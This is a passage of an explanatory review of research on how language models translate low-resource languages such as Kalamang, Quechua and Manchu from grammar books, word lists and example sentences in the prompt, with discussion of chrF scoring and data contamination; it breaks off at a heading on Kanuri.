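# How language models learn unfamiliar languages and codes from written descriptions

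## What a language description contains and how translation from it is scored

Language models learn to translate mostly from the enormous amounts of text they process during training. This text is largely in the bigger languages, most of it in one language at a time and only a small part paired with translations. Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages don't have that much text, but many have reference works. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) reports that over half of languages have both a dictionary and a grammar. Since about 2023, researchers have therefore tried putting a description of the language in the model's prompt and asking it to translate a sentence immediately. The description can be a grammar book, a bare word list or a set of formal rules.

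### A toy language

Six words and two rules can show what the parts of a description do. The words are *kelu* 'dog', *famit* 'child', *gupo* 'fish', *sorab* 'bite', *dinat* 'see' and *yom* 'old'. The subject comes first, then the object, then the verb. The suffix *-ne* makes a noun plural. There are no articles or verb endings, so 'The dogs bite the child' is *kelune famit sorab*.

A word list pairs words with their translations. Someone who has only the six entries above can recognise *famit* and *sorab* in that sentence, and may guess that *kelune* has something to do with dogs, but cannot tell whether the dogs or the child bit the other. Real lists are often shorter. According to NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT*, a newsletter post on translating languages that models were not trained on, the public lists for many languages hold only a few terms, such as the numbers from one to ten.

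Parallel sentences are sentences paired with their translations. Suppose the reader has two of them and no word list:

- *kelu famit sorab*: 'The dog bites the child.'
- *kelune famit sorab*: 'The dogs bite the child.'

Only one word changes, so *kelu* must mean 'dog' and *-ne* must have something to do with the plural. But *-ne* might go on any plural noun or only on a plural subject, and the two pairs don't show whether *famit* or *sorab* means 'child'. A third pair, *kelu famitne dinat* 'The dog sees the children', shows that *-ne* is not limited to subjects and that *famit* means 'child'. The reader still can't tell what *gupo* and *yom* mean, because no sentence contains them.

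Linguists usually print their examples with an extra line in the middle:

```
kelu-ne   famit   sorab
dog-PL    child   bite
'The dogs bite the child.'
```

That middle line is the interlinear gloss, which gives the meaning or function of each word part. *Leipzig Glossing Rules*, by Comrie, Haspelmath and Bickel, sets out the conventions that most linguists follow. Each gloss stands under its word, hyphens divide the word and its gloss into the same number of parts, and abbreviations in capitals, such as PL (plural) or OBJ (object), stand for grammatical functions. With the gloss, one example is enough to identify all three words and the suffix. But the reader has to identify the biter from the translation underneath, because the toy language has no subject or object markers to gloss.

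Where a language does mark objects, the gloss shows which word is the object. Aycock and colleagues reprint an example from the grammar book of Kalamang, an Indonesian language with fewer than 200 speakers, in which *sor=at* stands above "fish=OBJ", so the reader can see what the dog ate. The gloss also uses the labels IAM and PLNL, which are not in the standard list of abbreviations, so a reader has to look them up elsewhere in the book. Comrie and colleagues also warn that a gloss rarely explains fully how a word is built, and that it is part of the linguist's analysis, not the data. Two linguists may therefore gloss the same sentence differently.

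Grammatical explanations are the prose in which a grammar book states its rules. For the toy language, they would be the two sentences about verb position and *-ne*. With those and the word list, a reader can build *famitne gupo dinat* 'The children see the fish', even though no example contains it. Explanations also leave gaps. Neither rule covers adjectives, so 'old dog' could be *yom kelu* or *kelu yom*, and a single example would settle which. Real grammars are harder to learn from because linguists write them largely for other linguists. Aycock and colleagues note that the Kalamang book aims to describe theoretical phenomena, not to teach the language. They classified about four fifths of its text as explanation.

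### Applying rules, inferring rules, and training

Building *famitne gupo dinat* from stated rules is a different skill from inferring the rules from three sentence pairs. A model given the rules has to look up each word, attach *-ne* where the English noun is plural, and move the verb to the end. Without them, it must compare the examples, guess what *-ne* does, and check that guess against the remaining pairs.

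Models that are bad at applying rules also make different errors from models that are bad at inferring them. The first kind drops the suffix or leaves the verb in its English position even when given the right rule. The second kind may follow a wrong rule quite consistently, for instance by putting *-ne* on subjects only.

A grammar book contains both rules and sample translations, so a good translation made with the book in the prompt does not show whether the model applied the rules or learned from the samples. Experimenters separate the two skills by withholding part of the material. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, gave models a complete set of formal rules and a sentence to translate, but no sample translations. Linguistics olympiad puzzles instead give solvers a handful of sentence pairs and require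 them to work out the rules.

None of these tests changed the model's weights, the numerical values set by training. Using material in the prompt without changing the weights is called in-context learning, and the model can no longer use the toy language once the prompt is gone. Training on the material (called fine-tuning when the model already exists) changes the weights, so the model can afterwards translate without a description in the prompt. Aycock and colleagues tried both methods with the same Kalamang sentences. They put the sentences into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google model, and separately trained a small translation model on them, which took about an hour on one graphics processor.

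Sentence pairs can be used to train a translation model or included in a language model's prompt. Explanatory prose, such as a paragraph about clitics, suits only the prompt, because a translation model trains on source texts paired with their translations. Grammar books therefore became worth trying as direct input only when models could take long free-form documents in the prompt.

### Why experimenters want unseen languages

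If a model's training data included a language, the model may translate correctly from memory, without using the description. Aycock and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to translate from English into Nepali with no description, and it scored 42.5 out of 100 on chrF++, a measure of overlap with a correct translation. With a whole Nepali grammar in the prompt, it scored 42.6. An experimenter who ran only the second test could have credited the grammar with a skill the model already had. For Kalamang, the score with no description was 11.0, which leaves room for a description to improve it.

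A more direct form of exposure occurs when the test sentences and their translations end up in the training data. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They removed test sentences that already overlapped heavily with the training text and trained clean baseline models. They then added the remaining test sentences to the training data under controlled conditions. The larger model's scores rose by up to 30 points on BLEU, an older measure of overlap in word sequences that also runs to 100. Better translation ability would have raised scores about as much on a new test set, but the average gains on the leaked sentences were up to 26 points larger than those on unseen sentences.

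Leaked test pairs had no measurable effect on scores in Acehnese, Wolof and Yoruba, three languages that Kocyigit and colleagues had kept out of the training data, even after the models had seen each pair 100 times. A model apparently needs some knowledge of a language before it can benefit from a leak. This is only partly reassuring for work on unseen languages, because leaks inflated scores about two and a half times as much in the 8-billion-parameter model as in the smaller one, and the models that researchers now test with grammar books are probably much larger than either.

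It is also hard to be sure that a model has never seen a language. NLP News counts about 1,500 languages with findable text on the web, and considers it likely that most models have seen some data in most of them. Developers seldom disclose their training data in enough detail to check. In practice, an unseen language is one with almost no text in the training data, and it can stop being unseen if someone publishes a grammar of it online, because later models can train on that grammar.

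Petty and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing languages with vocabularies generated from scratch, so the words cannot have appeared in any model's training data. Their second reason was that a model given a real but obscure language may produce something that resembles a better-known related language instead of using the description. If that answer is partly right, it is hard to tell whether the model learned from the description. However, generated languages are less realistic because they have little of the ambiguity that makes real translation hard.

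### Scoring a translation

Scoring compares the model's output with a reference, a translation that the experimenter accepts as correct. The simplest score is exact match, which is 1 if the two are identical and 0 otherwise. This works well for translation into the toy language, where an English sentence such as 'The dogs bite the child' has one correct rendering. It works less well for translation into English, because 'The dogs are biting the child' is also a good translation of *kelune famit sorab* but scores 0 if the reference is 'The dogs bite the child'. Researchers who work on natural languages therefore mostly measure how much the output overlaps with the reference.

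The usual measure in this field is chrF. It cuts output and reference into all their runs of one character, two characters, and so on up to six. Precision, P, is the share of the output's runs that also occur in the reference, averaged over the six lengths. Recall, R, is the share of the reference's runs that also occur in the output, averaged in the same way. The score combines them:

F = (1 + b²)PR / (b²P + R)

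Recall counts b times as much as precision. With b = 2 the formula becomes 5PR / (4P + R), and most papers multiply the result by 100. *CHRF++* (Popović, 2017) compared values of b by how well the scores agreed with human ratings of translation quality. The average correlation was 0.574 for both b = 2 and b = 3, and 0.562 for b = 1. Popović chose 2 because too much weight on recall can favour systems that produce overlong sentences.

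The same paper introduced chrF++, which adds single words and pairs of neighbouring words to the character runs before averaging. Popović suspected that plain chrF scored some poor translations too highly. Adding words and word pairs raised the average correlation slightly, to 0.585, but she could test this on only two target languages, English and Russian. Aycock and colleagues prefer chrF++ because the word pairs make it sensitive to word order.

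The toy language can show how sensitive the scores are. Suppose a model has to translate 'The dogs bite the child'. The table gives the scores for the correct answer and two wrong ones, with spaces left out of the character runs.

| Output | What it means | chrF | chrF++ | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *kelune famit sorab* | The dogs bite the child | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| *kelu famit sorab* | The dog bites the child | 68.0 | 65.6 | 0 |
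| *famit kelune sorab* | The child bites the dogs | 59.1 | 56.8 | 0 |

The last output contains all the right words but reverses who bit whom. It shares all 16 single characters with the reference, 13 of 15 pairs, 10 of 14 triples, and 7 of 13, 4 of 12 and 1 of 11 of the runs of four, five and six characters. These shares average 0.591. Because the output and reference are equally long, P, R and F all equal this average. chrF++, which is meant to capture word order, also counts the three words, which all match, and the two word pairs, which don't. This lowers the score from 59.1 to 56.8, a drop of only about two points. The same swap would lower the score less in a longer sentence, since more of the text would stay intact.

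The output that lost its plural suffix has a P of 0.77 and a lower R of 0.66, because what it contains is more or less right but some of the reference is missing. Weighting the two equally would give a score of 71.2. Setting b to 2 gives recall more weight, which lowers the score to 68.0.

Real models can also get high overlap scores while mistranslating most sentences. Petty and colleagues tested GPT-5-nano, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5 models of 2025, on a grammar of 57 rules. It produced all the right words, in any order, for 80.4% of the sentences and averaged 85.6 on chrF++, but only 4.6% of its translations were correct. The full GPT-5, on a grammar of 8,037 rules, reached a chrF++ of 90.9 with 48.7% correct. The gap between chrF++ and the percentage correct often widened as the grammars and sentences grew, so overlap scores tend to be least trustworthy on the harder tests. Exact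 match has the opposite weakness because it gives a translation with one missing suffix the same zero as gibberish, so a zero doesn't show how much of the description the model used.

The same questions arise for ciphers and for the protocols that AI agents negotiate among themselves, because a model must use a key or specification to translate messages into a code it has not seen before. Most such messages have one correct reading, but an output that swaps the sender and recipient of a payment would still share most of its characters with the correct output.

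## Translating Kalamang from one grammar book

In 2023 Garrett Tanzer, Mirac Suzgun, Eline Visser, Dan Jurafsky and Luke Melas-Kyriazi published Machine Translation from One Book, the benchmark (a fixed test for comparing models) that made this subject widely known. The task is to translate between English and Kalamang using the language's one grammar book, a word list and a few hundred sentence pairs. In much of the later work on grammar books in prompts, researchers reuse these materials or dispute the conclusions people drew from them.

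### Kalamang and its documentation

About 130 people speak Kalamang, according to Visser's grammar, which Aycock and colleagues quote. Most live on the biggest of the Karas Islands, just off the coast of West Papua province in eastern Indonesia. The language belongs to the Greater West Bomberai family and is unrelated to English. It has almost no presence on the web, so a model can't have learned much of it in training.

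Kalamang has the same basic word order as the toy language, with the object before the verb. *An Incomplete Loop* (2024) includes a short sketch of Kalamang grammar drawn from two databases of language features. Adjectives follow nouns, negation comes at the end of the clause, and there are no articles. Unlike the toy language, Kalamang has no regular plural ending for nouns, so someone translating into English often has to work out from context whether *bal* means 'dog' or 'dogs'.

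Here is the object phrase from one of Visser's examples, a sentence about gathering villagers that Aycock and colleagues reprint along with the explanation above it in the book:

```
sontum   leng-et=at
person   village-NMLZ=OBJ
'the village people'
```

To translate this phrase from English, a translator needs the words for 'person' and 'village'. The suffix *-et* turns *leng* 'village' into *lenget* 'villager'. The object marker *=at* is a clitic, a grammatical marker that attaches to the edge of a phrase, and linguists write it with an equals sign. Visser explains that *lenget* takes *=at* when it is the last word of the object phrase, and that clitics always come after suffixes. Someone who knew only that *=at* marks objects might put it on *sontum* 'person'.

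Visser published a dictionary with more than 3,000 definitions in 2020 and the grammar in 2022. The grammar is about 500 pages long and has more than 1,000 glossed and translated examples. Aycock and colleagues count about 3,300 sentence pairs in total when other sources are included. They consider this as much as, or more than, thousands of other poorly resourced languages have. Kalamang is therefore fairly well documented, though rare in training data, and results for it may not carry over to a language with only a short grammar and word list.

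### The original test

The benchmark has 50 test sentences for each translation direction. Its designers supplied the grammar, a word list with parts of speech and English meanings, and a separate set of sentence pairs. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of these pairs as 375, while Aycock and colleagues give 400.

The book is long for a prompt. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Eyuboglu and colleagues put the book's original typesetting source at 484,000 tokens. (Aycock and colleagues give a figure of about 100,000, but they count whole words in a cleaned text without typesetting commands.) The designers therefore prepared shorter versions alongside the full plain text. One has about 100,000 tokens and contains the chapters they judged most important for translation. Another has about 50,000 and consists of an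 overview chapter, a table of word parts with their meanings, and the complete word list.

The choice of excerpt can matter more than its length. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a compressed version of the whole book for Llama 8B, a small Meta model that can take 128,000 tokens. It did about as well as a hand-picked excerpt of 60,000 tokens in the prompt, and it beat the first 130,000 tokens of the book by 11.0 chrF points. The hand-picked excerpt therefore scored roughly 11 points higher than an opening stretch about twice as long.

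The designers also tried retrieval, in which a program picks examples that resemble the sentence to be translated. Aycock and colleagues followed their method. For each word of the test sentence, the program found the five sentence pairs that shared the longest sequences of characters with it. The resulting prompts averaged about 850 words, less than a hundredth of the length of the book.

For comparison, a person who did not speak Kalamang translated the test sentences using the same materials. A baseline like this is needed because nobody knows what score the materials make possible. Even someone who learned the book perfectly would often lose points for choosing different words from the reference translation.

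Google repeated the experiment in its technical report on Gemini 1.5 (2024), this time with the whole book in the prompt. Petty and colleagues conclude from each paper that the models clearly had some ability to translate and did fairly well compared with the human learner, but their translations were not as good as the learner's.

Aycock and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash because the larger Pro model was too expensive to run on such long prompts. With no description of Kalamang, Flash scored 11.0 on chrF++ when translating into Kalamang and 12.7 into English. With the whole book, it scored 34.4 in both directions. Adding the rest of the benchmark's materials, the word list and the separate sentence pairs, raised the scores to 43.7 into Kalamang and 46.1 into English.

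Aycock and colleagues also read a few of the English outputs. Without a description, the model got only a name and the borrowed word 'fiber' right in one sentence, and the rest was unrelated to the original. With the whole book, it conveyed the sentence's general meaning. In another sentence, it got most of the meaning but used the wrong verb tenses and wrote 'sacrifice' where the reference had 'medicine'. Translations that score in the mid-thirties can thus be useful as a rough guide but unsafe to rely on for details.

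### Objections to the design

A test of fifty sentences is so small that a few lucky translations could make one method look clearly better than another. If a change in the prompt improves five translations by 30 chrF points each and leaves the rest unchanged, the average rises by 3 points. Aycock and colleagues cite an estimate that a difference of about 3 points is enough for over 90% of people to agree that one system is better.

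Aycock and colleagues merged the two sets into a single test set of 100 sentences and used it for translation in both directions. This helps, but they acknowledge that the set is still far smaller than a usual translation test, which they put at 500 to 2,000 sentences. They also ran their experiments on 1,012 sentences each of Nepali and Guarani. Those tests are large enough, but the model already had some ability in both languages.

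The sentences are also short and easy. To measure how easy, Aycock and colleagues used Google Translate to translate the English sentences into Dutch, German, French and Spanish, then had Gemini translate between each of these languages and English. Gemini scored far above 50 in these languages, while all the Kalamang scores in the study were below 50, even with a full set of materials. The comparison may exaggerate the gap a little, since one machine's translations may be easy for another to reproduce, but the gap is still large.

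Aycock and colleagues had two complaints about the human learner. The first was that the learner may have picked up some Kalamang from the test itself. Someone who works through fifty Kalamang sentences sees the same words in new contexts, and can use a guess from the tenth sentence to understand the fortieth. A model that receives each sentence in a fresh prompt starts from the same materials every time. Learning during the test would have raised the human score and made the models look worse than they were.

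The second problem is that, in the Gemini evaluation, the learner rated both the models' translations and their own. A rater may recognise and favour their own sentences, and is unlikely to notice a model's error if they misunderstood the same passage of the book. This is a serious problem for translations into Kalamang, because the rater's idea of good Kalamang came from the same materials the models were given. It is smaller for translations into English, which any English speaker can compare with the reference.

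Neither complaint led to a better human comparison. Aycock and colleagues left out human ratings because they could not engage proficient speakers, and they didn't recruit a new learner. Omitting the ratings removes the biased rater but leaves only overlap scores, which can be high even when most of the translations are wrong. The finding that models did worse than a human therefore still depends on the original learner, whose advantage nobody in these studies measured.

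Aycock and colleagues also objected to the benchmark's use of chrF, which they say ignores word order, and switched to chrF++. The objection is basically right but a bit overstated, because many of the character sequences that chrF compares extend across word boundaries and change when words move. Swapping the biter and the bitten in the toy language lowered the chrF++ score by only about two points more than the chrF score. The switch was worth making, but it does little to help distinguish a correct translation from one with the roles reversed.

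The test sentences may also have leaked into the models' training data. Aycock and colleagues note that the sentences have been online since November 2020, on the dictionary's website and in its public code repository. They argue that this doesn't matter because they always compare scores with and without the book, and the scores without it are extremely poor. This argument is mostly convincing, but it would fail if a model had stored the test pairs in a form it could use only after learning a few words from the book. The experiments by Kocyigit and colleagues make that at least conceivable, since leaked pairs helped their models only in languages in which the models already had some ability. Testing on newly collected sentences would settle the question.

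Two more criticisms would apply even with a perfect test set. The benchmark did not separate the book's examples from its explanations, and it did not compare the prompted models with a good conventional translation system. Aycock and colleagues did both.

### Kalamang scores in 2026

*A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) tested translation from Kalamang into English on 500 sentences held out from the grammar book. Without the book, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 12.03 on chrF++, the older GPT-4.1 scored 11.34, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 11.27. With sections of the book in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 27.76, higher than any score the researchers got by training the same model on artificial sentence pairs.

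The scores without the book are close to what a model can get without knowing the language, because any two English sentences share many single letters and some letter pairs, and a model can also copy names. Visser's grammar has been public since 2022, so GPT-5.2 may well have been trained on it. If so, the model learned too little from it to translate Kalamang.

*SIEVE* (Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia, 2026) used the benchmark to test a training method on Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. Without the book in the prompt, the model scored 15.88 on chrF before training and 24.48 afterwards. The paper is inconsistent about whether the trained model matched the same model with the book in its prompt.

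These are the main scores for Kalamang into English without any further training:

| Study | Model | Material in the prompt | Test sentences | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aycock and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Flash | None | 100 from the benchmark | chrF++ | 12.7 |
| Aycock and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Whole book | 100 from the benchmark | chrF++ | 34.4 |
| Aycock and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Book, word list, 400 sentence pairs | 100 from the benchmark | chrF++ | 46.1 |
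| Asawa and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | None | From the benchmark | chrF | 15.88 |
| Ravikumar and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | None | 500 from the book | chrF++ | 12.03 |
| Ravikumar and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 500 from the book | chrF++ | 11.27 |
| Ravikumar and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Sections of the book | 500 from the book | chrF++ | 27.76 |

The scores in this table don't reliably rank the models. Qwen3-8B scores higher than the far larger GPT-5.2, but part of the gap comes from the use of different measures. GPT-5.2's outputs score 13.25 on chrF and 12.03 on chrF++, which also counts matching words and word pairs, and wrong translations rarely contain these. The remaining 2.6 points probably reflect differences in the test sentences and prompts, since neither model knows Kalamang in any useful sense.

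Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 27.76, against 34.4 for its predecessor, but it received only sections of the book and translated different sentences, so the lower score may not mean that it makes worse use of the book. Scoring rules can also differ. Aycock and colleagues, for example, counted only the first line of each response so that added commentary would not affect the score. Ravikumar and colleagues warn that their scores are not directly comparable with those in earlier papers.

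Differences within a single study are more informative than differences between studies, because the test sentences and the scoring stay the same. The whole book added 21.7 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the sections added 16.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so material from the book helped a great deal with Kalamang in both studies. The second figure may be too high, because the test sentences come from the grammar itself, and a section in the prompt can contain a test sentence beside its translation unless the experimenters remove it first.

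The overall scores with the book may understate how well the strongest models of 2026 could translate with it. Ravikumar and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 no material from the book, and they chose Gemini 2.5 Flash partly because it is cheap to run. Asawa and colleagues worked mainly with models of about 8 billion parameters.

Kalamang may also be an unusually favourable case. Ravikumar and colleagues ran the same test on Tuatschin, a Romansh dialect of Switzerland, and on Mandan, a critically endangered language of North Dakota. Adding sections of the relevant grammar to the prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by only 1.2 points for Tuatschin and 0.8 for Mandan. The researchers suggest that a grammar helps most when the model has no knowledge of the language. That could explain the small gain for Tuatschin, because the model has probably seen related Romansh text, but not the one for Mandan,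 which they describe as absent from the training data. Mandan's gain is more likely small because its words are long and seldom recur, since one word can hold as much information as an English phrase. About 64% of the words in the Mandan sentences are distinct forms, against 36% in Kalamang, so a Mandan word in a test sentence is less likely to have appeared in the prompt.

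## Whether models use the examples, the word list or the explanations

Aycock and colleagues separated the examples in the Kalamang book from the explanations to find out which had raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's scores.

### Splitting the Kalamang book

They used the book's formatting to split it into two files. One held the glossed examples and the words or phrases printed with a translation, about 18,000 words in all. The other held the rest of the book, about 81,000 words of explanatory prose. Gemini 1.5 Flash then translated the same 100 test sentences with the whole book in the prompt, with each file alone, with the benchmark's separate word list, and with the short prompts of retrieved examples.

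The table gives the chrF++ scores. Coverage is the share of the distinct words in the correct translations that also appear in the prompt.

| Material in the prompt | Length in words | Score into Kalamang | Score into English | Coverage, Kalamang words | Coverage, English words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 | 45.7% | 77.0% |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 | 41.4% | 69.4% |
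| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 | 35.0% | 66.3% |
| Word list only | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 | 54.3% | 58.5% |
| Retrieved examples | 850 | 38.9 | 33.4 | 46.3% | 67.8% |

Removing 81,000 words of explanation did not lower the score for translation into English. The examples alone scored 34.7 and the whole book scored 34.4, a difference far too small to matter on 100 sentences. Removing the examples lowered the score by 7 points.

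Translation into Kalamang scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book than with the examples alone. This is the only result here that seems to favour the explanations, and part of the gap came from untidy formatting of the examples. When Aycock and colleagues reformatted the examples as a clean sequence of sentence, gloss and translation, the score rose to 33.7, which is 0.7 points below the whole book.

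Models given only the explanations still did much better than models given no description at all. This is limited evidence that they follow the rules, because the explanations also contain many translated words, which may account for some of the improvement. For instance, a model could learn the word *lenget* 'villager' from the passage on it and ignore everything there about clitics.

The same pattern appeared in the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, whose prompt could not hold the whole book. With the examples, it scored 9.7 when translating into Kalamang and 22.1 when translating into English, but with the explanations it scored only 3.3 and 14.3.

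The last row is probably the most useful for anyone who pays for long prompts. About 850 words of well-chosen examples scored 4.5 points higher than the whole book for translation into Kalamang and one point lower for translation into English.

### Coverage and the remaining gap

The correct Kalamang translations contain 374 distinct words. The whole book includes 171 of them and the examples file includes 155, so 16 occur only in the explanatory prose. A model might do better with the whole book simply because the book contains those 16 words.

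To test this, Aycock and colleagues plotted the scores of 17 prompts against their coverage and fitted a straight line for each translation direction. The line accounted for 84% of the variation in scores into Kalamang (R² = 0.84) and 87% into English. Every prompt fell inside the 95% band around the line. They concluded that the explanations give no significant advantage beyond the words they contain.

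Their published figures allow a closer look at the 3.6-point gap. The line for translation into Kalamang is approximately:

score = 14.4 + 0.37 × coverage

The whole book has 4.3 percentage points more coverage than the examples, which predicts a gain of about 1.6 chrF++ points. That leaves 2 points of the actual gain unexplained, but the typical prompt lies about 4 points from the regression line, so the difference could easily be chance. The explanations may still contribute something, but too little to detect in a test of this size.

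Coverage is also a cruder measure than the good fit suggests. The book's example sentences without glosses scored 26.6 for translation into Kalamang, while the examples retrieved from that collection scored 38.9. Both prompts have 46.3% coverage, so something else must explain the 12-point difference. Most likely, a relevant example is easier to use when it isn't mixed in with a thousand others.

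For translation into English, the measure has a further problem because it counts English words, and any grammar written in English contains many of them. The explanations cover 66.3% of the English test words and the word list only 58.5%, yet models scored slightly higher with the word list. When an English word appears in a paragraph about clitics, the model doesn't learn which Kalamang word it translates. The regression for translation into Kalamang is therefore more informative.

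### A translation model that cannot read the prose

Aycock and colleagues trained NLLB, a small Meta translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the book's roughly 1,200 sentence pairs. It could not use the explanations, but it scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang. Gemini scored 34.4 with the whole book in its prompt and 26.6 with only the sentence pairs.

NLLB scored 28.6 and Gemini 33.1 when translating into English with the same pairs. Another 400 pairs raised NLLB's scores to 38.7 into Kalamang and 36.9 into English. A model can therefore score in the mid-thirties without any grammatical explanations, although one able to read them might in principle have scored higher with them.

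The Nepali and Guarani tests are larger, so small differences in score mean more. Gemini did worse on Guarani with the whole grammar than without it. Translating into Guarani, it scored 26.6 with no description, 22.2 with the whole grammar, 25.8 with only the examples and 19.3 with only the explanations. Examples retrieved from a separate set of translated sentences, not from the grammar, raised the score to 29.2. In Nepali, which Gemini already translated well, no prompt changed the score by more than a point.

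### Judging sentences and predicting glosses

Translation may be the wrong test for a grammar book, because linguists write grammars to analyse sentences. Aycock and colleagues therefore gave Gemini two tasks closer to that purpose.

In the first task the model saw a real Kalamang sentence beside a scrambled copy and had to pick the real one. The experimenters swapped two neighbouring words, swapped two words at random, or shuffled the whole sentence. Guessing gives 50%, and on English sentences Gemini scored 99% or 100%. In Kalamang, the examples matched or beat the whole book on all three versions, by up to 5 percentage points, and beat the explanations by up to 18. (None of the experimenters speaks Kalamang, so some scrambled sentences may be acceptable.)

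The second task was to write the interlinear gloss for 97 sentences. Gemini labelled 45.4% of the word parts correctly with the examples, 40.1% with the whole book, and 21.0% with the explanations alone.

So the book's explanations didn't help with these tasks either. A different account of the grammar did help. Aycock and colleagues generated it from Grambank, a database that records features of the world's languages in a standard form. For each feature, such as whether a language has definite articles, the prompt gave the values for Kalamang and English and an explanation of what the feature means. Adding this to the examples raised accuracy on the scrambled sentences by up to 3 percentage points, and on glosses from 45.4% to 46.1%.

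Aycock and colleagues take this as evidence that models can use grammatical information when the task calls for it and the information comes in a useful form. The gain on scrambled sentences gives some support for this, but the gain on glosses gives very little, since it was only 0.7 percentage points on a test of 447 words, which amounts to a few word parts.

### Sixteen languages

Hus and Anastasopoulos (*Back to School*, 2024) tested GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model, on 16 languages, including Kalamang, Wolof and Guarani. They compared four prompts. The first contained only the translation request, the second added dictionary entries, the third added parallel sentences, and the fourth added a grammar book of up to about 200 pages.

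When translating from English, the model scored best with the words and sentences but no grammar in 12 of the 16 languages, and with all three in only three languages. When translating into English, it scored best with all three in six languages, with just the words and sentences in four, and with no help in the other six.

Adding the grammar lowered the score for translating into Kalamang from 41.9 to 37.3 but raised the score for translating from Kalamang into English from 27.6 to 34.8. The largest gain was for Natugu into English, where the score rose from 9.9 to 23.7.

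These gains from grammar books don't show whether the explanations helped, because a complete grammar also contains translated examples, and Hus and Anastasopoulos did not separate the examples from the prose. In a language with few other sentences to draw on, the examples could account for the whole improvement.

They also used regression to predict the score with the full set of materials. The model's score with no materials was by far the strongest predictor, with an R² of 0.64 for translation from English and 0.85 for translation into English. Adding dictionary size, the number of parallel sentences available online, and the length and readability of the scanned grammar raised these to 0.76 and 0.93. Five predictors can fit 16 languages quite well by chance, so the details deserve little weight. They also suggest that a grammar is most worth including for languages with fewer than about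 1,000 parallel sentences, which is more plausible.

### Southern Quechua with hand-picked grammar passages

A model may fail to use a rule because the prompt contains the wrong passage, or because it can't apply the right one. In *Shortcomings of LLMs for Low-Resource Translation*, Court and Elsner (2024) designed their study to distinguish these two causes. They used four models to translate 50 sentences from Southern Quechua, spoken in Peru, into Spanish.

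Court and Elsner used a program to gather material for their prompts. It split each word into its parts and looked up their meanings, found passages about the suffixes in a grammar written for students and teachers, and picked three similar sentences from a collection of translations. They then corrected the meanings and grammar passages by hand, deleting irrelevant entries and adding passages the program had missed. The scores below are from BLEURT, a metric that uses a trained model to estimate translation quality; higher is better.

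| Material added | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 8B | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Similar sentences | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Grammar passages | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Grammar passages, corrected by hand | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Word-part meanings | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Word-part meanings, corrected by hand | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

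Correcting the word meanings helped every model, but correcting the grammar passages changed almost nothing. Poor retrieval therefore can't be the main reason the grammar passages didn't help.

GPT-4o had already learned a good deal of Quechua, and its translations seemed to get worse with any added material, though the decline looks less serious in human ratings. Court and Elsner gave each translation up to 3 points, for a maximum of 150. GPT-4o scored 108 with nothing added and between 99 and 110 in the other setups they tried.

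They also counted errors in the subject or in the tense and mood of the verb, which grammar passages ought to prevent. GPT-4o made 17 of these errors in 50 sentences with nothing added to the prompt, 13 with word-part meanings, and 11 when the prompt also contained the grammar passages and similar sentences. Even if the passages caused all of the last drop, they prevented only two errors.

### Manchu and an enciphered copy of it

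Pei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, tested GPT-4o on 337 sentences of Manchu, a critically endangered language of northeast China. They built up the prompt one component at a time, keeping the best version of each before adding the next.

GPT-4o scored 21.9 on chrF when translating into English with no help. Dictionary entries for the words raised the score to 31.8, and entries for the suffixes raised it to 32.9. Adding common word combinations made little difference to chrF but improved the other measures. Ten similar sentence pairs then raised the score to 33.7, while ten random pairs hardly helped. Adding grammar excerpts matched to each sentence brought it to 33.8 at most, and instructions to analyse the sentence step by step lowered it slightly.

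This order puts grammar at a disadvantage, since a component added late can only fix errors that remain after the earlier ones. A fairer design removes one component at a time from the full set. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) reports such a comparison for a small model trained to translate with these materials. The dictionary again mattered most, followed by parallel sentences and then grammar passages.

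The grammar excerpts may have added little partly because they repeated information in the Manchu dictionary. Manchu builds its word forms entirely with suffixes, so a dictionary that explains each suffix already contains much of what a grammar would include about them.

GPT-4o might also have known some Manchu already. To keep such knowledge from helping, Pei and colleagues enciphered the test sentences, the dictionary and the examples, replacing each vowel with the next vowel and each consonant with the next consonant, so that *amban* became *encep*. They then tested six models. Scores fell only slightly, except for that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which fell more, probably because it had seen more Manchu in training. The models were therefore translating mainly from the prompt. The test did not cover the grammar excerpts, which Pei and colleagues left out because they mix Manchu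 and English words and are hard to encipher.

### Kanuri and its native speakers

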